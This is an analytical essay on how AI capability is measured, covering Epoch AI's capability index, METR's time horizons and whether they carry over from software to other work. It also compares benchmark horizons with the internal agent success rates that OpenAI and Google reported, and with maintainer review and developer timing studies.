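Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Sceptics reply that neither the ECI nor any other measure of AI ability is an interval scale. In the ECI's case, they object to σ. On a benchmark with α equal to 1, rises from 27% to 50%, from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% each count as one unit of capability, but the benchmark results don't establish that these improvements are equal. Ho and colleagues chose σ because it was simple and roughly the right shape, but another S-shaped curve could fit about as well while spacing the models differently. The equation also assumes that the curve has the same basic shape on every benchmark.

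Whether the units are equal matters most for claims about whether progress is speeding up. GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's list, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. Scores rose 24 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and another 24 in the 15 months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2. If the points are equal, progress has almost doubled in speed, which fits the title of Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. But researchers write new benchmarks to tell the current best models apart, and many recent ones test the kinds of reasoning that recent models were trained for, so a change in the tests could look like a change in the models. METR's suite has a similar change, from one-step tasks to longer ones, so faster trends in both measures are not quite independent findings. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*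 (Barry, 2026) introduced better-justified estimates of the index's uncertainty, but these can't show whether its units are equal.

Hours are no better as a direct measure of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4.9 hours, and Opus 4.6's is about seven hours longer. If ability were proportional to hours, that one upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computer to Opus 4.5.

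The sceptics suggest that the exponential growth in AI time horizons may reflect how long people take on hard problems rather than how fast AI is improving. The time a person needs rises sharply as a problem approaches the limit of what they can do. A beginner might take twice as long as an expert on an easy crossword and a hundred times as long on a very hard one, without the expert being a hundred times better at crosswords. If human time rises exponentially with difficulty, AI systems that improve steadily will have exponentially growing time horizons.

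In practice, the objection rules out fewer claims than it seems to. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are less than a tenth of a point apart on the ECI, and no plausible choice of σ would make that gap as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The index can therefore support a claim that one advance was much bigger than another, but a claim that progress sped up by 30% depends on the units being equal.

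Lizka Vaintrob (2026) shares much of this scepticism in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, but makes an exception for time horizons. Vaintrob argues that most benchmarks are loose collections of tasks, and that the designers' choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. FrontierMath's main collection has 300 problems, so a jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved. That could reflect a broad improvement in mathematics or a single new skill that made 60 similar problems solvable. Combining benchmarks may not help much, because 20 that show the same trend may provide only about three independent pieces of evidence. Vaintrob considers time horizons among the more natural units because they estimate a quantity that, like an AI agent's profits, exists outside the test.

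The two positions are compatible because they concern different quantities. Hours are by definition the right unit for how long a job someone can hand over, and 12 hours is twice six, but they are as arbitrary as any other scale for how much more able one model is than another. Even measuring job length requires an accurate conversion from results to hours, which METR's graph lacks between 2 and 30 minutes.

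### Putting people on the ladder

Credential labels rely on a scale that runs from ordinary people through students to experts, and that AI systems move up. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to build one by adding groups of people to the data behind the ECI, treating each group as another model and taking its scores from published studies. The last column below is a rough conversion using Ho and colleagues' formula.

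| Group | Capability | Horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 5 seconds |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 3 minutes |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2 hours |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 10 hours |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 3,100 hours |

The groups rank in the expected order, and GPT-5, at 2.81 in this version, falls between a single expert and a committee. Fable 5.2 should be about one unit higher, since it is as far above GPT-5 on the ECI as GPT-5 is above GPT-4. That would put it above the committee but below the top performers.

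The task lengths in the last column are a poor measure of what the people on the ladder can do. An average person can do jobs that take longer than five seconds, and someone who knows no chemistry can still spend a day repairing a fence. The link between benchmark scores and task length comes from AI models, which tend to get better at both together.

The rungs are based on little data, as most groups have only two to four scores. The top performers are a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the best player on GeoBench, a geography test. One of the skilled generalists' scores comes from a single doctoral student in computer science. Another is 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, because Rein and colleagues chose questions that non-experts got wrong.

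The order also depends on which tests are included. The Lab got this order after removing eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly common-sense tests that are easy for people but were long hard for AI systems. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts. Ordinary people had taken the common-sense tests and done well, while the experts' scores came mostly from difficult science exams. The Lab then guessed some of the missing scores, which moved most of the expert groups back above the average human. The average human still ranked higher than the Lab thought right.

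More data would help, since nobody doubts that chemists could pass a test of common sense. But it would not put people and AI systems on a single scale, because abilities don't go together in AI systems as they do in people. Even among AI systems, the ranking changes with the subject. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164 on the overall index, but 164 to its 167 on an index built only from software engineering benchmarks.

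## Do human hours carry over from software to other work?

A software time horizon is a good guide to another kind of work only if two things are true. First, tasks that take people longer there must also be harder for AI, so that human time predicts which ones a model fails. Second, the task length at which a model fails half the time must be about the same as in software. A field can meet either condition without the other. If a model completed nearly every two-minute job in some field and almost no ten-minute ones, human time would predict failure very well, but a 12-hour software horizon would be badly misleading. If a model completed 60% of jobs whether they took a minute or a week, there would be little point in calculating a horizon.

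Software largely meets the first condition. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* suggests this is because AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for any one step. If this is right, human hours should carry over best to fields where longer tasks contain more steps that depend on one another.

### Nine benchmarks

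METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks in programming, mathematics, science, computer use, video and driving. METR mostly used published scores, and estimated how long people would need for the tasks.

Some of these estimates are rough. For MATH, a set of competition problems, Thomas Kwa timed himself. For OSWorld, in which a model operates an ordinary computer desktop, METR divided the length of recorded demonstrations by 0.72, because people succeeded on only 72% of the tasks. For the AIME, an American school competition with 15 questions in three hours, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, then divided each question's time by a strong contestant's chance of solving it. On those assumptions, the last question takes about 24 minutes, but the contestant has only a one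 in ten chance of solving it, so it counts as about four hours. "Human time" in mathematics therefore partly measures how hard people find the question, which makes it less surprising that it predicts failure.

| Field | Does human time predict failure? | 50% horizon, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | Yes | about 100 minutes |
| Competitive programming | Yes, strongly | 50 to 200 minutes or more |
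| Competition mathematics | Yes | 50 to 200 minutes or more |
| Graduate-level science questions | Only for weaker models | 50 to 200 minutes or more |
| Operating desktops and websites | Assumed, not tested | about 2 minutes |
| Questions about long videos | Barely | not calculated |

Horizons in programming, mathematics and science were doubling every two to six months. Across all fields, doubling times ranged from about three months for the AIME to about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured by a different method. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

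Computer use is the clearest case of a field with a different horizon. Its horizon was about 50 times shorter than software's but was growing at a similar rate. That gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was nearly two years behind. Poor tools may explain some of this, since inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined in OSWorld. But poor tools would not obviously explain the equally short horizon on WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying text.

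The two-minute figure also assumes that computer tasks get harder with length at the same rate as software tasks. With only one overall score per model, METR could not estimate both the horizon and the steepness of the curve, so it used the steepness from software tasks. If computer tasks get harder more slowly, the true horizon could be quite different.

METR compared scores on videos of different lengths and found that length hardly mattered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. By extrapolating, METR estimated that the model's score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. A question about an hour-long film may depend on only two or three moments, so a longer film doesn't necessarily require more steps.

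A film's running time isn't the time a person needs to answer, because people can skip ahead. METR therefore also tested GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark that records the length of the relevant clips. The model's success rate fell by less than one percentage point each time that length doubled, and the data were consistent with no fall. Clip length isn't human time either, so the video results don't show whether the time people actually took to answer would have predicted failure better.

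Even within software, not every measure of a job's size predicts how well a model will do on it. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on higher-paying jobs than on lower-paying ones.

### Six thousand job tasks

The nine benchmarks include almost nothing that a manager or a nurse does. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, covered far more of the economy. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. They turned 6,648 of these tasks into 12,078 concrete assignments, each with all the necessary information in its prompt. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each assignment, answering in at most 700 words.

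People with experience of the work said how long each task takes and rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. The models scored 7 or above, which counts as success, 60% of the time. They reached 8 on 49.7% of assignments and 9 on 27%.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder. With t as the human time in minutes, the fitted curve is

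log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀(t)

| Human time | Job tasks, average of 41 models | METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 81% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 56% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 33% |

The models are different, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. As tasks lengthen from ten minutes to 40 hours, success falls by 15 percentage points on the job tasks and by 60 on METR's. Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the slope on METR's 2025 data and got −1.08 for each tenfold increase in time, four times as steep as their own −0.27.

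In its nine-benchmark study, METR considered the link between human time and model success too weak for a horizon to be meaningful if most models' log-odds of success fell by less than 0.25 each time human time doubled. For the job tasks, the drop is about 0.08 per doubling. Even in the group of occupations with the steepest drop, personal care and service, it is only 0.12.

Calculating horizons from the job-task curve anyway gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of under three seconds. Both come from the same modest record of success, and neither would help someone decide what to delegate, which shows why METR wanted a minimum.

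Doubling times are just as misleading. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success on tasks of an hour and a half rose from 60% to a little over 70%, a gain of about 0.44 in log-odds. With a slope of 0.27, that gain equals 5.4 doublings of task length in 15 months, or one every 2.8 months, close to the 2.7 months that Mertens and colleagues report. With METR's slope of 1.08, it equals only 1.4 doublings, or one every 11 months. Mertens and colleagues recognise this problem and prefer to report the rise in success rates, which was 8 to 10 percentage points a year. If that pace continued, models would do 88% to 97% of such tasks acceptably by 2030, though they regard this as a fast scenario.

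### Why the slopes differ

Software work also produces a flat curve when researchers test it this way, so the difference doesn't seem to arise because software is unusual. In the same survey, computing and mathematical occupations had a slope of −0.29, about as flat as the rest. In roughly half of the occupational groups, including legal work and healthcare support, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

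Mertens and colleagues considered several statistical explanations for the difference in slope. METR's suite includes tasks that take seconds, but leaving out the shortest tasks only changed its slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in the reported times would flatten the curve, but the typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the difference. Most models' individual curves were no steeper than the combined curve.

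Unreliable ratings could also flatten the slope, because a largely random verdict doesn't depend on the length of the task. But random verdicts would have to make up about three-quarters of the total to explain the whole difference from METR's slope, which is hard to believe when the raters know the work. Faults may also be harder to notice in the answer to a week-long task than in the answer to a short one.

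The most convincing explanation is that the models had to do different things. An agent on one of METR's eight-hour tasks has to produce a program that works, and an early mistake can ruin everything built on it. A model in the survey wrote a few hundred words in one go, even if the task would have taken a person a week of reading and discussion. The survey also left out work that involves opening files, using software or going back and forth with colleagues. In the long tasks that remained, people probably spend their time on something other than a long chain of steps.

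Human hours therefore predict failure best when they reflect the number of dependent steps that the AI system must also take. When a model can do the work in a single answer, an employer learns more from the share of answers that are good enough than from how long the work takes a person.

AI success rates can also differ between kinds of work that take people about the same time. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index took people a median of 11.5 hours, and the best system in 2025 passed on 2.5% of them. The curve for the job tasks gives a 56% success rate at 11.5 hours. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

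### Ten minutes of judgement

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included two tasks that depend on judgement: designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the evaluation designs useful, but models are getting better at producing them. Newsroom America reports that designs from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Both findings can be true because a proposal can be competent without being worth a research team's time.

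The argument-scoring task, on which models did worse than people, was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which METR (2026) had also used in September to evaluate Opus 5.5. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's items, each of which pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of it. Experts rate qualities such as how central the critique's target is and how successfully the critique attacks it, then give the critique an overall mark. They need to judge whether a particular objection is good, but don't need to know the answer to the underlying question, such as whether people have free will.

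One of the texts is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated the strength of this objection at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, because that premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim comes from the second premise, which implies that her moral beliefs are true. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 rated the objection 0.9. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches the wrong conclusion after little reasoning.

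A time horizon measured on software badly overstates how well models rate short items. An expert needs about 5 to 15 minutes to rate one, so judged by human time, rating is far easier than the week-long software tasks that the best models now complete half the time.

The size of the gap is harder to establish. Epoch AI reports LMCA scores as the correlation between a model's overall marks and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The experts don't fully agree, so the highest achievable score is thought to be about 85. In the first version of the dataset, Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and most had no second rater. Someone with similar training might agree with Cooper's marks partly because they think alike. Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia is a plain error of logic, but on other items a low score could reflect a reasonable difference of opinion. *The Counterexample Game*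 (2026), in which models repeatedly find counterexamples to a definition and repair it, found that even well-trained people can disagree about what makes a counterexample good. It also found that more rounds produced longer analyses but not necessarily better ones.

METR has seen the same contrast in research and planning. In June, Claude Mythos 5 excelled at METR's hardest software tasks, but METR saw it make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks, but were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgement or anticipating an adversary.

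### Is training the reason?

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can check a programming attempt in seconds by running tests, as often as the developer likes. An expert would have to read every attempt at designing an evaluation, and it might take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Developers can therefore give models far more practice at tasks with checkable answers. Evaluators also prefer these tasks because they are easier to check, so the best-known measurements of AI ability come from the kind of work models have practiced most.

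The timing of recent progress supports this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all focused on programming and mathematics. It did not find the same speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test whose set-up has not been a focus of reinforcement learning, though there was too little early data to be confident of the difference. Cooper and colleagues found that letting models reason at length before answering, which had brought rapid gains in mathematics and coding, didn't typically make them better at rating arguments. That result is from 2025, and newer models may reason better.

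Other evidence suggests that training on checkable tasks is only part of the explanation. Models with greater general ability also did better on LMCA, and the designs for new evaluations improved within a year, so at least some progress carries over. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* searched METR's records of AI agents at work for properties that might explain why they are so much better at some tasks than others, and found little or no support for any hypothesis. The author attributes this mostly to limits in the data and method. METR's suite was also poorly suited to detecting an effect of checkability, because a program can score nearly every task in it.

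A competing explanation is that models lack context. METR's staff know which evaluations they already have, which ones failed and what they need next, while a model has only what someone has written down for it. A new employee would be at a similar disadvantage. If missing context is the main problem, better briefing should close much of the gap in evaluation design, but it would do little for rating arguments, where everything relevant is on the page. Models fall short on both tasks, so missing context probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

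METR now qualifies its conclusions by type of task. In an evaluation published in November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### Working out the hours from the failures

Timing experts in every field would be slow and expensive. BRIDGE, a method that Liu and colleagues published in February 2026, is meant to avoid this by estimating human times from AI models' results. For a task that nobody has timed, it estimates the difficulty for AI, then converts that to a human time using a straight line that Liu and colleagues fitted to METR's timed tasks.

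Liu and colleagues checked BRIDGE's time estimates against human times on two benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the time of the first person or team to solve the task. Language models asked to guess the times did much worse, but BRIDGE's estimates still explained only 45% of the variation. On SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE also sorted repairs into the right time bracket more accurately than the language models did. Both benchmarks belong to fields that METR's suite already covers, so these checks show that the line works for new tasks in software and security, but not whether it works for law or nursing.

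In a new field, BRIDGE assumes that a given failure rate corresponds to the same number of human hours as it does in software, which is what needs testing. Suppose rating a philosophical argument takes a person ten minutes, but models fail at it as often as they fail at a ten-hour programming task. BRIDGE would estimate that the rating takes a person ten hours. A horizon calculated from such estimates would be the same for philosophy as for software, because the assumption guarantees that they match.

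The error could be large. In the job tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied, the log-odds of success fell by only 0.64 as task length rose from ten minutes to 40 hours. If these tasks separate strong models from weak ones at an ordinary rate (a = 1 in the formula that Liu and colleagues use), BRIDGE would estimate that the 40-hour tasks take about 1.7 times as long as the ten-minute ones, when they actually take 240 times as long.

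Liu and colleagues applied BRIDGE to GDPval's professional tasks and to MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. They did not compare its estimates with human times, although this could be done for GDPval, whose professionals reported how long their tasks took. They also found a doubling time of about six months across four sets of tasks, which they present as independent confirmation of METR's trend. It is only partly independent, because some of the passes and failures are new but the conversion into hours comes from METR's data.

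### Eighteen scales instead of one

If task length matters in one field and hardly at all in another, an evaluator could describe tasks by several kinds of difficulty. The most developed such system is ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. Of its 18 scales, eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the task is and its volume. Human time enters through the volume scale, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need.

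Each scale has a written rubric with levels from 0, for a task that makes no such demand, to 5 and above. A question about a rare disease might be at level 4 for knowledge of natural science but only level 1 for logical reasoning, while a logic puzzle about coloured hats might be the other way round. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks, and tested 15 language models on them.

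A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it would succeed half the time, found by plotting its success rate against demand. This applies the idea of a 50% time horizon to 18 separate scales, giving a profile instead of a single number. The profiles also show what a benchmark actually tests. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also required a good deal of specialised knowledge.

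Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program for each model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, using only the question's 18 demand levels. Microsoft, whose researchers helped to develop ADeLe, reported about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure should be compared with a baseline, since always predicting success would be 75% accurate for a model that answers three-quarters of questions correctly. The more impressive result is that programs using the demand levels predicted better than programs using the text of the question, especially on kinds of task and whole benchmarks that were absent from the training data. An employer faces the same problem when judging whether a model can do a job that no benchmark covers.

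However, a model can answer most of ADeLe's questions in a single response, so these results provide little evidence about projects that take an agent hours of work. A long project may make different demands at each stage, and a single rating could miss the stage that causes the project to fail. The 18 scores are also much harder to put in a headline than "a week of human work", and they can't be projected into the future as easily with a single line on a graph.

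## Does an hour on a benchmark equal an hour of work inside an AI company?

AI companies can track which tasks their own researchers give to agents and how often the agents complete them. In November 2026 OpenAI published such figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. GPT-6 Astra has a benchmark horizon of about 40 hours, so one would expect it to complete most four-hour tasks.

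### How OpenAI counts a success

The tasks are those OpenAI's researchers chose to give to coding agents, so the sample changes from month to month. "Researcher" here includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI explained in September that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and that the results excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The human times are estimates. OpenAI used an updated version of the method for the November comparison.

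An automated judge may be too generous. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge for the Remote Labor Index accepted more than twice as much work as human judges did. The changing sample could also bias the trend in either direction. If researchers learned which requests were hopeless and stopped making them, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. If researchers began to trust agents with harder work, the success rate would understate their improvement. OpenAI warns that delegation may have changed.

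Success also depends heavily on the type of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second result as stumbling on "core software engineering", which is too broad because serving code is a specialised field where speed matters a great deal. The result is still surprising, because making code run faster is one of the things that leading models do best on METR's benchmark. Those benchmark tasks come with a self-contained program and a fixed score, while serving code has to work with everything else the company runs.

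Google has published comparable data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, its leading model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some components of AI research are being automated but that humans remain involved. Decrypt reported in October that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute.

### Twelve minutes or seven hours

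In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the data from both companies to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam compares 80% horizons, with the benchmark horizons converted from ECI scores into METR's hours. For the models the companies were using, the benchmark horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

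Naam also gives a converted horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models as of 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If Naam used the same internal horizons in both comparisons, the remaining figures can be calculated from them.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
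| Internal 80% horizon (26.7 hours divided by 133 or 177) | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Ratio for the models in use | 33 | 41 |
| Implied benchmark 80% horizon | 6.6 hours | 6.2 hours |

One check on the benchmark side of the comparison uses the rule that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon. GPT-6 Astra is 16 points above GPT-5, or 3.2 doublings. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 3.6 hours, so Astra's should be about 33 hours. The 80% horizons of recent models have been between a tenth and a quarter of their 50% horizons, so Astra's 80% horizon should be between three and eight hours. Naam's figure of 6.6 hours is within that range.

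The internal success rates must also be converted to a horizon. One way is to draw the type of curve METR uses through OpenAI's two published success rates, placing each at the logarithmic midpoint of its time band (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
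| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The comparison converts benchmark scores to an index and then to hours on one side, and classified sessions to a curve and then to minutes on the other. Each step adds error, but these rough checks suggest that Naam's arithmetic is reasonable.

Choosing 80% makes the gap look larger, but even at 50%, Astra's 40 hours on METR's tasks is about 18 times the internal 2.2 hours. The choice of threshold matters even more for the rate of progress. Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. On the curves above, the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double, but the 50% horizon doubled in five. Agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattens the curve and holds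 down the 80% horizon, as it does on METR's suite. Measured by the 50% horizon, progress inside OpenAI would be only a little slower than METR's latest benchmark trend, in which the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

### Can the objections close the gap?

Naam answers three criticisms of the comparison. One is that the ECI is the wrong index for estimating a model's horizon, because it combines many benchmarks, including some that have little to do with long software projects. But a factor of 33 is five doublings, so the index would have to be wrong by about 25 points to explain it, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The discrepancy is also large without the index. If Astra's 80% horizon is between a tenth and a quarter of the 40 hours that METR measured, it is between four and ten hours, or 20 to 50 times OpenAI's internal figure.

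The criticism is stronger against the ratios of 133 and 177. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would normally go with a 50% horizon of at least 107 hours, well over twice what METR found for Astra. Those ratios also compare the best models anywhere with the agents that OpenAI and Google staff were using, so 33 and 41 are fairer figures.

Another criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Even if it is, that wouldn't explain why OpenAI's own models do so much worse at OpenAI than on benchmarks. Anthropic's lead on the ECI is also too small for this explanation to work. Claude Fable 5.2 is eight points above Astra, which is 1.6 doublings, or a factor of three. If the whole lead carried over to internal work, OpenAI's 12 minutes would become 36.

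Anthropic has published an internal measure, but nobody can convert it into a time horizon. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It shows that Anthropic delegated far more work to Claude, but not how often Claude succeeded at tasks of a given length. METR saw more of the company's evidence, but outsiders cannot check it because of the redactions. Naam reasonably asks Anthropic to publish data like OpenAI's.

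The most serious criticism is that some tasks inside an AI company may be impossible. People have completed most of the tasks on METR's benchmark, or at least checked that they can be done. But a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that is actually in another team's system, or to make a wrong idea work. No person could do those tasks either, but the agent's attempts still count as failures. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were like this, a 46% success rate overall would mean 57.5% on the possible tasks. Dividing both October rates by 0.8 gives new curves.

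| Share of tasks nobody could finish | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 40% | 7.4 hours | 2.4 hours |

Impossible tasks lower the 80% horizon much more, since a fifth of the sample is enough to put 80% out of reach for any agent. At a plausible 20% impossible, the internal 80% horizon is still only a ninth of the benchmark's 6.6 hours. At 40% it would be more than a third, but that share seems too high. Agents completed 79% of the monitoring tasks, so at most 21% of those were impossible, and OpenAI may already have excluded some impossible requests as uncertain.

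### An insider's hour

Naam's comparison also assumes that an hour represents the same amount of work on both sides, which is doubtful. METR's hours are the time a newcomer would need, while an estimate of how long a job would take at OpenAI is presumably for an employee who already knows the code.

On the four issues that METR timed with both contractors and maintainers, the contractors took about 80 minutes longer. If the same is true at OpenAI, a job that takes an insider 12 minutes would take a newcomer about an hour and a half, and the gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to a little over four. If we also assume that 20% of the tasks are impossible, the curve above gives an internal 80% horizon of about two hours, a third of the benchmark figure.

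However, the same two corrections raise the internal 50% horizon only from 2.2 hours to about 5.5, still a seventh of METR's 40. Both corrections are rough, since the 20% is a guess and the 80 minutes comes from four short issues. But they suggest that much of Naam's factor of 33 comes from comparing different units at a demanding success rate, and that a real several-fold gap remains.

### What is different about real work

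Part of that gap probably comes from unclear goals. METR's tasks state what counts as success, but a researcher may not know quite what they want until they see a first attempt. If they then tell the agent to try something else, the task no longer counts as completed without human help, even if the agent did what it was originally asked. Models also did worse on GDPval's professional tasks when the requests left out details.

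Companies also have a lot of existing code, with undocumented conventions and dependencies. An agent on a benchmark can usually build its solution however it likes. Inside a company, it may have to use a colleague's half-finished tool, avoid breaking another team's experiment, or wait for permission. METR found that models do worse on the messier half of its tasks, but even those tasks leave out most of the coordination with other people.

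Mistakes also do more damage inside an AI company. Bad serving code could interrupt a product that millions of people use, while a failed benchmark run wastes some computing. It is therefore sensible for an agent to ask before doing something risky. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired and tested it, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Most managers would be pleased with an employee who did that, but a strict count of unaided successes might exclude it.

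Counting only unaided successes therefore understates how useful an agent is, since a short correction takes a person far less time than doing the whole job. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved some human help. If that was still true in October, the 35% of tasks that agents finished alone would be less than half of their successes, and their total success rate, with or without help, would be more than 70%.

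Even without corrections, an agent can be worth using when its success rate is well below 80%. By the formula Patwardhan and colleagues used for GDPval, trying the agent first saves time if running it and checking its work take less than the human time multiplied by the agent's success rate. For a task that takes a person three hours, a 46% success rate allows 83 minutes for running and checking. The 25% success rate for serving code allows only 45 minutes, and a missed mistake could be expensive. An employer needs to know how long checking takes and what an error costs, as well as the agent's time horizon.

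### Would a maintainer accept the code?

METR's benchmark mostly uses automatic tests, whereas people review code before it goes into a real project. To measure the difference, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects in 2025. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was good enough to use without changes. The usual problems were too few new tests, poor documentation and untidy code. METR estimated that a person would need another 20 to 30 minutes to fix a passing solution, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task.

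Later models did better, but the gap remained. In a March 2026 note, listed in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had maintainers of some of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified review AI-written repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. Reviewers can be too strict, so METR also had them review human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted, and adjusted for how often they rejected those. Human contributors would normally get comments and a chance to try again, but the models did not, so the rejections show how much work remained after the tests passed rather than the limit of what the models could do.

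Such rejections affect horizons in the same way as impossible tasks. If reviewers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, even a model that passed the automatic tests every time would have a success rate of only 50%, and so no 80% horizon. Current models may well write more acceptable code than the 2024 and 2025 models in the March study. But even a modest rejection rate could explain much of the difference between METR's 80% horizons and OpenAI's.

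### Timing developers with and without AI

Another way to measure how much AI helps with real work is to time people with and without it. METR did this in a randomized trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers provided 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, that took about two hours each. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

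| | Effect of AI on the time per job |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers' mistake is as important as the slowdown. Even though they had just done the work, they misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. Companies that ask their staff how much time AI saves them will probably get similar errors.

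These developers knew their projects so well that they could often write the code faster than they could explain the job, wait, and correct the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's benchmark horizon of about an hour at the time therefore didn't mean it would speed up their two-hour jobs. A newcomer to the same projects might have worked faster with the same tool. The size of the slowdown was uncertain because the study had only 16 developers, and the 95% interval ran from 2% to 39%.

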